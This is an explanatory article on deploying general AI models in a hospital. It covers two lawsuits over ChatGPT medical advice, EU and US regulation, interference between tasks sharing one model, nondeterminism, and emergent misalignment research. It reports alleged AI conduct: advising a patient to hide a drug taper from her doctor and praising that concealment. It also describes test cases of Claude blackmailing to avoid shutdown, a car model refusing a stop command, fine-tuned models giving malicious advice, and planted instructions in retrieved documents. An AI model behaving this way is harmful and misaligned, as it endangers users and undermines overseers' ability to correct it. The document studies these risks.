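Two lawsuits filed in San Francisco in 2026 concern medical advice from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Both involve GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. No court has ruled on the claims in either case.

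Bowen Wan was a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy. The drug lamotrigine had reduced her seizures but sometimes made it hard for her to find words. Amazon laid her off in late 2025, and she needed a new job to have a chance of staying in the United States. A family friend found her dead in her apartment on February 14, 2026.

The New York Times obtained all of Wan's ChatGPT transcripts. She and the chatbot had exchanged more than 270,000 messages since early 2023, on subjects including her relationships, health insurance and medicines, according to *Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice* (Cara, 2026). *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) describes an earlier exchange from the newspaper's report, in which Wan asked about cutting her pills without telling her doctor. ChatGPT replied that she could "absolutely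 do that" and called it a recognised practice, using a name that several medical professionals told the newspaper they had never heard.

The rest of this account comes from allegations in the lawsuit her parents filed against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on October 27. They say that on January 16 Wan began following a plan from ChatGPT to cut her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero in about 25 days, so that she would speak more fluently in job interviews. The chatbot sometimes suggested that she talk to her doctor, but they say it advised her not to mention the plan before an appointment on January 29. When she declined a blood test that would have revealed the plan, it praised her "very robust avoidance strategy". She later reported fatigue, trouble speaking and possible seizures, which ChatGPT attributed to withdrawal.

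According to the parents' filing, Wan died on or about February 12, and the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. The filing lists her blood lamotrigine level as 0.64 micrograms per millilitre, below the laboratory range of 3 to 14. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on the parents' claims that the taper contributed to her death and that OpenAI put growth ahead of safeguards.

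OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on February 13, so it was available throughout the weeks of the taper.

The length of the schedule alone does not show that the advice was wrong. The drug's American label recommends reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks, and this schedule took 25 days, so a safeguard that compared only the number of days with the label would have let the plan through. If the allegations are true, the plan was dangerous mostly because no doctor knew about it and the chatbot explained away the warning signs. An analyst who asked in advance who would catch a bad answer would naturally have named the user's doctor, but ChatGPT allegedly told her to hide the plan from her doctor.

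The other plaintiff, Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and Altman on July 22. He says that in 2025 he asked ChatGPT about recurring dizzy spells, and that it recommended he limit his movement and stay at home. When he asked about tenderness in his groin, it allegedly answered that this was probably nothing dangerous. The next day he was in hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs caused by blood clots, which nearly killed him. According to his suit, doctors thought his lack of movement had probably caused it.

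The suit claims that ChatGPT at first told Winters to consult a medical professional but later stopped doing so. In *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a press release from his lawyers at Tech Justice Law, Winters says that ChatGPT misread serious symptoms for six weeks. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that he also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence.

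Pusateri responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. He added that treating chatbots as the only explanation for people's medical decisions oversimplifies the problem and could keep people from tools that help them. Patients did ignore symptoms and stop taking their medicines long before chatbots existed, and two lawsuits cannot show how often ChatGPT makes this more or less likely. But the product's tier depends on what people do with its answers, not on what the company says it is for, and OpenAI's own figure shows that millions of people ask it medical questions.

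### Treat every chat as critical, or restrict it

The cautious approach is to treat every open chat as potentially critical, so that nobody has to guess which conversations will turn dangerous. Wan's taper plan grew out of a worry about job interviews, in an account she had long used for ordinary advice, and OpenAI could not have predicted it from any label it attached to the account in 2023.

Treating all chat as critical in the same sense as the dose check would be enormously expensive. If clinicians spent one minute checking one question from each of ChatGPT's 40 million daily health users, they would need about 83,000 eight-hour shifts every day. Automatic checks would be cheaper, but they need requirements to check against, and nobody can write those for every possible conversation. A provider that promised tier 3 for all chat would probably apply tier 2 methods and call them tier 3.

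In a weaker but more practical version, the provider keeps ordinary standards for most of the chat and adds a few protections that apply whatever the subject. Winters asks the court to order one such protection, which would require ChatGPT to end a conversation when the user needs immediate medical help. This could also do harm, because somebody who is frightened of hospitals may take the end of the conversation as a reason to do nothing. A protection that checks only single messages would also miss much of what Wan's parents describe, which built up over several weeks.

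The alternative is to restrict what the chat may discuss, which is clearly the better choice for the canteen. The hospital limits the chat to menus and room bookings, and sends every question about allergies to the kitchen staff. Visitors lose very little, and the hospital can again describe and test the chat's task. The main drawback is that a nurse who gets no answer about paracetamol may ask a public chatbot on a phone, where the hospital has no safeguards. The restriction works better if the ward also has an approved place to ask.

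A general assistant loses much more. If OpenAI barred health questions from ChatGPT, 40 million people a day would have to look elsewhere, and some of them can't easily reach a doctor. The ban would also miss some health questions. A question about speaking more fluently in interviews doesn't look medical, and a filter built for English would not have caught Wan's messages, which were largely in Chinese.

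A deployer also cannot count on the provider to keep a restriction in place. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* describes another suit, by the parents of a man who died of an overdose. They allege that ChatGPT refused to discuss recreational drugs until OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and answered such questions afterwards. If that is right, a hospital that had relied on the refusals would have lost its safeguard without changing anything itself.

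Restriction therefore suits a chat with a narrow purpose, provided the hospital enforces the limits itself. A general-purpose assistant has to accept some critical conversations and treat them differently once they begin. Even the canteen chat needs one exception to its limits. If a visitor types that her father has collapsed at the next table, replying that the chat can only help with menus and room bookings would be a tier 3 failure, so the software has to recognise such a message as it arrives.

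## What the law asks of the model and of each use

The hospital's tiers do not bind anyone outside it. Regulators use their own classes, which depend mostly on a system's stated purpose, whereas the hospital's tiers depend on the harm a wrong answer can do. The two approaches usually give similar results for a dose check but can give very different ones for an open chat.

### Models and high-risk systems in the EU AI Act

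The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities and the systems people build on them by the risks those systems pose, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The dose check is one such system, made up of the model, the hospital's instructions, the link to patient records and the pharmacist's screen.

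| | General-purpose model | High-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | The company that makes the model | The provider of the system, with lighter duties for the deployer |
| What they must do | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Manage risks, check data quality, keep logs, provide for human oversight, show accuracy and robustness, and have the system assessed before use |
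| Start date | August 2, 2025 | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the use |

Makers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, test them against attack, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. None of these duties requires anyone to test how the model handles morphine doses. The Act broadly follows the division between upstream and downstream safety, and leaves most of the downstream work to the system's provider.

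A system can become high-risk in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that existing EU product law covers and that an outside body must assess. Or its use may be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency. Both depend on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

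Human review does not lower a system's risk class. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, a law firm's summary, explains that review does not change a system's purpose, so the draft treats human oversight as a duty that comes with high-risk status. The hospital, by contrast, moved its discharge letters down a tier because a doctor reads them.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

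Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Suppose a hospital buys a general chat assistant that its maker never offered for clinical use, and tells staff to sort emergency patients with it. The hospital becomes the provider of that particular high-risk system in place of the maker.

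The hospital then needs evidence that only the maker has. The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) require the maker to supply, where relevant, technical documents sufficient to assess compliance, the system's known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. A maker that refuses can face a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The list of failure modes would be especially valuable, because the hospital might otherwise discover them while treating patients.

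The maker owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption is fair to a company whose product is misused, but it also gives makers of general systems a reason to exclude high-risk uses in writing, even if they expect customers to go ahead anyway. A hospital that ignores the exclusion takes on the provider's duties without any right to the maker's help under this rule.

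Under its draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat a system as high-risk if its maker presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A line in the terms of service excluding those uses is not enough if the maker's examples or marketing promote them. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, but even those will not be binding, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High Risk Guidelines*.

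Article 25 also requires companies that supply a model for somebody else's high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, access and help the provider needs to comply. This requirement has no equivalent opt-out. It applies even to general models under an open licence, although it is unclear who would sign the agreement when a hospital downloads the weights.

### Which duties already apply

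The EU had planned to apply the high-risk rules from August 2026. The July amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses on the Act's list and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards, the one on quality management, according to European Parliament Research. Article 25 is one of the postponed rules, so a hospital cannot yet use it to obtain documents from a model's maker.

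Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the duties on general models still apply. The European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026, but makers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. One duty, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, is to tell companies that build on a model about its capabilities and limitations. The Act's minimum list of what to disclose includes intended tasks, acceptable-use rules, input formats and the origin of the training data, but not an error rate for any particular use.

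The rules for medical devices may change again. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to a part of the Act under which most requirements would apply only through medical device law, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reported. The July amendments made this change for machinery but not for medical devices.

### The dose check under EU law

The hospital can work out its duties for task C in six steps.

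1. It identifies the system. The hospital rents access to a model and has built everything else in the dose check itself.
2. It writes down the intended purpose, which is to warn a pharmacist when a prescribed dose looks wrong for the patient.
3. It compares that purpose with product law. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions belongs at least to class IIa, and to class III, the strictest, if those decisions could cause death. An outside body must assess devices in all these classes. A missed morphine overdose can kill, so the dose check is probably in class III, and either class would make it high-risk under the AI Act.
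4. It works out who the provider is. The hospital built the system and uses it under its own name, so it is the provider from the start. If it had repurposed a finished assistant, Article 25 would have made it the provider. Writing prompts does not make the hospital responsible for the model as well. Even if it retrained the model enough to count as a model provider, its duties in that role would cover only its own modification, as CMS explains.
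5. It asks the model's maker for known failures and for access to test the model. From August 2, 2028 the maker will have to settle these matters in a written agreement. Until then the hospital depends on its contract and on the general information that the maker already owes.
6. It checks the dates. If the dose check is in use before August 2, 2028, the Act's high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, which may include a public hospital, they must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. Medical device law applies already.

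At the third step, the hospital might try to rely on the Medical Device Regulation's exemption for devices that a health institution makes and uses itself. The exemption removes most of the regulation's requirements, including outside assessment. Without that assessment, the dose check might also avoid high-risk status under the AI Act. But the hospital would have to show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, which could be hard because companies have sold dose-checking software for years.

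The dose check's risk class and paperwork do not extend to the canteen chat. For the chat, the Act requires little more than that visitors know they are talking to a machine. If the hospital offered all three tasks through one assistant, the whole assistant would be high-risk, because its intended purposes would include dose checking. If it offered them as three separate systems on the same model, only the dose check would have to be high-risk.

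This resembles the rule in embedded systems that every part must meet the highest safety level any part needs, unless the parts are separated. Here, though, the hospital can separate two systems by defining them as separate products, without showing that one cannot disturb the other. The Act does require a high-risk system to withstand faults that arise from its interaction with other systems, so an assessor could ask what happens to dose warnings when lunchtime chat overloads the servers. But the hospital doesn't have to start by assuming that the chat can disrupt the dose check, as it would under IEC 62304 if both were parts of one medical program.

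### Intended use in American medicine

In the United States, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. According to Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks at this intended use rather than the underlying technology, and finds evidence of it in labels, instructions and marketing. The same model can therefore be used in one product that is a medical device and another that is not.

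Human review matters more in the US than in the EU. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support software, which helps clinicians decide on care. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describe the exemption's four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record, and it must support a health professional's decision. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that nobody is meant to rely primarily on the software.

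The FDA's current *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) relaxes the agency's reading of the third condition. The FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. Arnold & Porter note that the agency does not define "clinically appropriate". JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* adds that the FDA removed two considerations from this condition: the level of automation, with people's tendency to defer to it, and the urgency of the decision. Both matter when a pharmacist has only a few minutes per prescription and may defer to a model because it is usually right.

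The dose check might pass the third condition, since the CITI Program, a training organisation, lists drug-interaction and allergy alerts among the typical examples. The fourth is harder to meet, because if the software misses an overdose, the pharmacist has nothing to review. The condition makes more sense for software that recommends a treatment than for software that checks for mistakes.

Another guidance document, the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), covers low-risk products for healthy living. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a program that encourages a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease is not a device, and the FDA does not enforce the device rules for one that links that lifestyle to a lower risk or impact of certain chronic diseases. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note that neither document specifically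 mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented both as a way to promote AI innovation. The agency also issued them without seeking public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size.

A general chatbot that tells a member of the public what a lump might be fits neither policy, because one covers advice to professionals and the other covers healthy living. It can still avoid regulation as a device if its maker offers it as a general assistant and claims no medical purpose. A company selling an app solely to assess lumps would be claiming a medical purpose, so it would probably have to meet FDA requirements even if the app sent every question to the same chatbot.

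There are good reasons to leave general chatbots outside the device rules. People have long looked up symptoms in books and search engines. Device review examines a product for a stated use, which an open chat does not have. A company facing such a review might block health questions, including those from people who cannot easily see a doctor. Courts can also award damages when advice injures someone, as the plaintiffs suing OpenAI are asking them to do.

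However, a reply based on someone's symptoms, medicines and earlier messages is closer to a consultation than to a page in a book, and courts can act only after an injury. The current rules also place a lighter burden on companies that say less about what their products are for. That is hard to defend when so many people ask a product about their health that the use is no longer incidental. A duty to monitor health conversations and report serious harm would address part of the problem without requiring the FDA to approve a general assistant for every question.

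### The lawyer who signs

In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that, after reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. The lawyer has this duty whether a trainee or a general model wrote the draft.

Courts have often relied on existing duties of this kind when dealing with AI. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring a certificate about AI use, but dropped the idea in 2024. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), which concerned invented citations, the English High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research.

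The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies something close to the hospital's tiers, in that how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. Ideas the tool generates may need less checking. A lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large set of contracts may not need to reread them all if she has tested it on a sample and found the summaries accurate. Work that calls for professional judgement stays with the lawyer. The opinion is advisory, since the states set the binding rules.

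These duties apply whatever purpose the model's maker stated, so they cover a lawyer who uses a chatbot that was not sold as a legal tool. But they protect people only when a lawyer is involved and checks the work. If a tenant asks a chatbot whether she can ignore an eviction notice, no lawyer is responsible for the answer.

### Uses that nobody stated

A stated purpose helps a regulator because it exists before anyone is harmed, identifies who is responsible, and gives assessors something to test against. General models weaken all three advantages. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that the intended purpose and risk class of general-purpose systems and AI agents can be harder to discern.

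The hospital's documents limit the canteen chat to menus and room bookings, so it is not high-risk, even under the Commission's broader reading of general-purpose systems. A nurse who asks it for a child's paracetamol dose is using it outside its intended purpose. If the hospital could have expected this, the Act calls it "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act requires providers to plan for such misuse only in systems that are already high-risk, so the hospital does not have to plan for it here, even though misuse is the canteen chat's main danger.

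The discharge letters may also fall outside the Act's high-risk category. Software that only stores or passes on medical documents is generally not a medical device in the EU, and the hospital could argue that drafting a letter from the record is similar. If that argument succeeds, a letter that nobody reads could be in the hospital's tier 3 without being high-risk.

One of the July amendments does base classification on consequences. The European Union no longer counts AI as a safety component if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience or service efficiency, but still counts any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. This is closer to the hospital's tiers, but it applies only to AI that is part of something else, so it does not help with a separate chat.

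The hospital therefore still needs its own tiers alongside the legal class. It should regularly read a sample of the canteen chat's conversations, with suitable privacy protection, and compare them with the chat's documented purpose. If nurses keep asking about doses and the managers allow it, a regulator could reasonably argue that the hospital has given the chat a medical purpose. The managers should block these questions or move the chat to tier 3 before a regulator makes that argument.

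## Finding what tasks share inside one model

The hospital has sorted its tasks, but it still cannot show that the canteen chat does not affect the dose check. It can search its general model for interference channels (shared items through which one task can affect another), as aircraft engineers do with multicore chips. For each shared item, it asks how an ordinary day of canteen chat could change or delay a dose warning.

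| Shared item | What could pass from the chat to the dose check | Can anyone close the channel? | Nearest counterpart in an embedded system |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and refusal rules | A rule written for visitors silences a dose warning | Prompt: yes, with separate files. Refusals trained into the model: no | Configuration settings |
| Conversation memory | A remark from an earlier chat turns up as a fact about a patient | Yes, if every dose check starts with an empty memory | Memory that two programs can write to |
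| Retrieved documents | An outdated or planted text enters the prompt | Yes, with a separate collection that only the pharmacy can change | Memory that two programs can write to |
| Tools and credentials | The chat changes a record that the dose check reads | Yes, with separate accounts and narrow rights | Devices such as motors and brakes |
| Caches | A stored answer to a similar question, or a small rounding difference | Yes, but partly at the provider's end | The processor's cache |
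| Batches of requests | A rounding difference that changes the wording or even the verdict | Yes, at some cost in speed, by whoever runs the servers | The shared bus, which normally affects only timing |
| Computing capacity | Delay, or no answer at all | Largely, with reserved capacity | Processor time |
| Weights while they stay fixed | No new influence, but both tasks have the same blind spots | Only by using a different model | A software library that both programs call |
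| Training and fine-tuning | A change meant for the chat alters the dose warnings | Only by not making the change | None |

### Prompts, documents and passwords

Each task has its own system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every request, but the engineers will be tempted to give all three the same opening. Suppose that opening tells the model never to give medical advice and to refer people to a clinician. This is sensible for the canteen task, but a pharmacist reads the dose-check messages, and the model may respond to a tenfold overdose by telling them to consult the pharmacist. Keeping the three prompts in separate files with no common text removes this link between the tasks.

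Refusal rules are harder to separate, because the provider trains many of them into the weights. If the provider makes the model more reluctant to discuss opioids in order to protect the public, the model may also become more reluctant to discuss them on a hospital ward. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tested models that turn a driver's speech into commands for the car, and one of them refused an instruction to stop. They note that many guardrails are plain-text instructions telling such a model how to behave. The hospital can write in its prompt that the reader is a pharmacist, which will probably help, but nothing guarantees that the model will act on it.

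Some assistants keep notes from earlier conversations and add them to later prompts. If a hospital uses one assistant with one memory for all its tasks, a nurse could mention weighing 60 kilograms while asking about a diet, and that number could appear an hour later in a prompt about a 20-kilogram child. The model could then calculate correctly and still approve three times the right dose. Each dose check should therefore receive only the prescription and the patient's record.

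Retrieved documents create a similar problem. Many systems search a collection of files and paste the best matches into the prompt. If the canteen and the pharmacy share a collection, an old leaflet about children's paracetamol, uploaded for the noticeboard, could displace the current dosing guide in the pharmacy's prompt. Anyone who can add a file can also hide an instruction in it, and a model cannot reliably tell instructions it should follow from text it should only read. The pharmacy needs its own collection, which the canteen's software cannot write to.

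Tools are programs that the model can call, such as the room calendar or the patient record system, and credentials are the passwords or keys that give it access to them. If the model used one account for everything, the canteen chat could open patient records. A visitor who asks it to move her mother to a quieter room might trigger a change to the mother's record, which the dose check reads the next morning. The record system would reject that request, whatever text the model produced, if the chat's account covered only menus and meeting rooms. Restricting the account is the hospital's closest measure to a partition in the embedded engineer's sense, because the model has no part in enforcing it.

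All these channels, except the trained refusals, reach the dose check through its prompt or through data that goes into the prompt. The program that assembles the prompt therefore works like the operating system that keeps partitions apart, and it has to meet the dose check's standard even if it also serves the canteen. But it is ordinary software, small enough to read in full.

### Queues and stored answers

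Lunchtime chat can delay a dose warning by filling the provider's servers or, if the provider limits how many requests one account may send per minute, by using up the hospital's allowance. In the second case, the dose check gets an error message even though the servers have spare capacity. The hospital can avoid this by using separate accounts for chat and dose checks. To avoid delays from full servers, it can pay for reserved capacity or run a model on its own computers.

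Queueing adds to the model's own response time, which varies widely. In the driving experiment by Feakins and colleagues, some models answered in under 0.1 seconds, while some that do better on other tasks took many seconds. A pharmacist can wait longer than a steering system can, but only if the hospital has set a maximum wait.

A cache saves work by storing earlier results. One kind stores whole answers and reuses them for similar questions. This suits visitors who ask when the canteen closes, but two prescriptions that differ only by a decimal point could get the same answer. The hospital should turn this kind of cache off for the dose check.

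Another kind stores the model's intermediate calculations for text that many prompts share, such as the standing instructions, so the server doesn't have to repeat those calculations. This can sometimes change an answer, for the same reason that the number of other requests on the server can, although in theory it never should.

### Why the same prompt can produce different text

A server usually processes many requests together, in a batch, because its chips work more efficiently that way. The other requests in the batch affect the dose check's answer, though mathematically they should not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, explains why.

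1. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round as they go, so the order of additions matters. Take a computer that keeps three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds that to 1,000, and adding a second 4 leaves it at 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.
2. The model adds up long lists of numbers for every piece of text it produces. The server's software divides these sums among the many cores of a chip, and picks the division that is fastest for the size of the batch.
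3. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. A dose check at three in the morning may run almost alone, and the same check at noon may run with many others. The server then adds the same numbers in a different order, and the results differ in their last digits.
4. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives every candidate a score. Even if the software always takes the candidate with the highest score, a tiny difference can reverse the order of two that are almost level.
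5. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so after one such reversal the rest of the text can develop differently.

A server that receives exactly the same set of requests produces exactly the same answers. Thinking Machines found that cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order, which engineers had often blamed for the variation, plays no part when a model generates text. The hospital, however, controls only its own requests and never sees the others. Other customers' requests affect the dose check only through how busy they make the server, not through their content.

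To measure the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with the software set to take the top-scoring token every time. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

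Both statements are true, so the experiment gives no error rate. For the dose check, the danger is in prescriptions where the model is almost evenly split between warning and not warning. The same prescription might pass at one time and trigger a warning at another. This variation also weakens the hospital's tests, because a check that caught every overdose in a quiet test laboratory may answer differently on a busy server.

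The fix is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Three kinds of calculation needed changing, and the hardest was attention, the step in which the model draws on earlier parts of the text. The usual method for attention divides a long text into a fixed number of pieces, so their size varies. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces and let their number vary. It also made the software lay out stored and new calculations the same way, which removes the effect of the cache.

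With the fix, all 1,000 texts came out identical, but the software ran more slowly. On a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with a first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers could use the fix only for dose checks and accept the delay there, but one that rents access has to ask the provider for the fix.

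Embedded engineers face a similar problem on multicore chips, where a busy program on one core can delay the brake program on another. In a shared AI model, other requests can also change what the model computes. Engineers can find, measure and remove the cause in both cases. With the model, anyone can confirm the result by sending the same prompt 1,000 times.

### How training for one task changes another

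The model's weights stay fixed while it answers questions, so a canteen conversation can't alter them. They change only when somebody trains the model further. The provider does this for each new version, and the hospital might also do it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning on discharge letters adjusts the weights to make similar letters more likely, but nothing in the procedure prevents the adjustment from also affecting other tasks.

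According to Feakins and colleagues, Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on certain seemingly harmless data, such as mathematical symbols, could have a range of unintended consequences.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as they expected, but it also gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. This effect, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas, is called emergent misalignment.

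Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to ordinary advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and produced a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They trained a separate copy of the model on each set, then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

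Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. A copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly. The subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than the obvious ones, and they are also harder to catch by skimming the training data.

Later experiments give an idea of how often this happens:

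- Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained copies of a small Qwen model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. They then asked each copy 168 questions from outside its field, eight times each. The medical copy gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial one 34.5% and the sports one 27.3%.
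- *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, whose misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7% after training on risky financial data. Its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.
- *Activation Oracles* (2025) tells a more reassuring story. The researchers trained six models on the same three kinds of bad advice but mixed in ordinary chat. Only one of the six became significantly misaligned, at 18%, and the other five showed almost no effect.

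The rates come from different questions and graders, so they are not a sound basis for ranking the models. The third result matters most in practice, because a provider normally trains on a broad mixture of data.

The likely explanation is that a model learns many characters from its training text, including villains and people who give terrible advice as a joke. When fine-tuning rewards bad answers about cars, the easiest adjustment is to strengthen such a character, which then also appears in answers on other topics. Wang and colleagues found support for this in GPT-4o, where they identified a pattern of internal activity that normally accompanies the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned copies behave better.

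Haseeb and Tahir checked whether the same parts of the model produced the misaligned behaviour in their three copies, which had learned from medicine, finance and sport. They ranked 368 attention heads, small parts of the model that carry information from earlier words to later ones, by how much each contributed to that behaviour. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. When they replaced the top five heads' output with that of the original model, misaligned answers on nine test questions fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial copy and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports copy, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy. So part of the channel can be traced to specific heads, at least in a small model, but much of the medical misbehaviour came from elsewhere in the model.

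These results don't show that a hospital's own fine-tuning would turn its model malicious. In the health experiment by Wang and colleagues, mild misalignment appeared only when a quarter of the examples (1,500 of 6,000) were wrong. If the hospital trained on 6,000 signed discharge letters, about three would be wrong at the error rates assumed when it sorted its tasks. The researchers warn, though, that a quarter is not a lower limit. The internal pattern they tracked was already more active when only 5% of the examples were wrong, even though the answers to the 44 questions still showed no misalignment.

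The damage can also be easy to undo. Training on about 120 examples of secure code lowered the coding model's misalignment score to 0.1%. Training for the same number of steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered it to 0.5%. Wang and colleagues caution that they studied only one kind of misalignment.

The experiments measure malice, but the hospital's pharmacist is worried about an honest mistake about morphine. No experiment described here trained a model to be a more charming canteen assistant and then measured whether it missed more overdoses. The experiments do show that training a model on one subject can change its behaviour in another that no engineer would have listed as connected.

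It is also hard to predict where the change will appear. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the resulting misalignment as broad but uneven from question to question. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers. This might one day serve as a warning, but a hospital renting a model can't see that activity. Attempts to keep the effect narrow have also had limited success. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites a comparison of methods in which none fully preserved the narrow bad behaviour while preventing the broad kind.

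### When good behaviour fails to spread

The evidence is mixed on whether good and bad behaviour always spread from one task to another. If they did, the hospital could at least rely on the provider's general safety training to carry over to the dose check.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working as an office assistant learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and it has the means to blackmail him. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the bad option in 22% of runs on average.

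The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%. But training on cases so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits that covered other situations, so a provider that looked only at the test would have thought the problem was almost solved.

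Training worked much better on conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. It matched the best result on the test with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in the audits. Good behaviour can therefore extend well beyond the training examples, but the researchers found which examples had this effect by trying many.

They also traced the original failure to the safety training for Claude 4, most of which had consisted of ordinary chat without tools. That had been enough for models that people mainly chatted with, but not for a model that could act through tools. A hospital that has seen its model behave flawlessly on canteen tasks has therefore learned little about how it will behave in a dose check, where it looks up kidney function in the patient record by itself. In one of the fictional tests, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved much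 more often when the story in the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This is relevant to hospitals because they like to give their assistants their own names.

Other results are mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that, in realistic chat and agent tests, a model trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as one trained on documents about misaligned AI. The two studies used different models, documents and tests, so each result may hold for its own setup.

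*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) may explain part of the disagreement. It describes two models that were trained on different documents about how they should behave, then given identical alignment training. They ended up with different values. The effect of a training step therefore depends on what the model learned earlier, which a deployer rarely knows.

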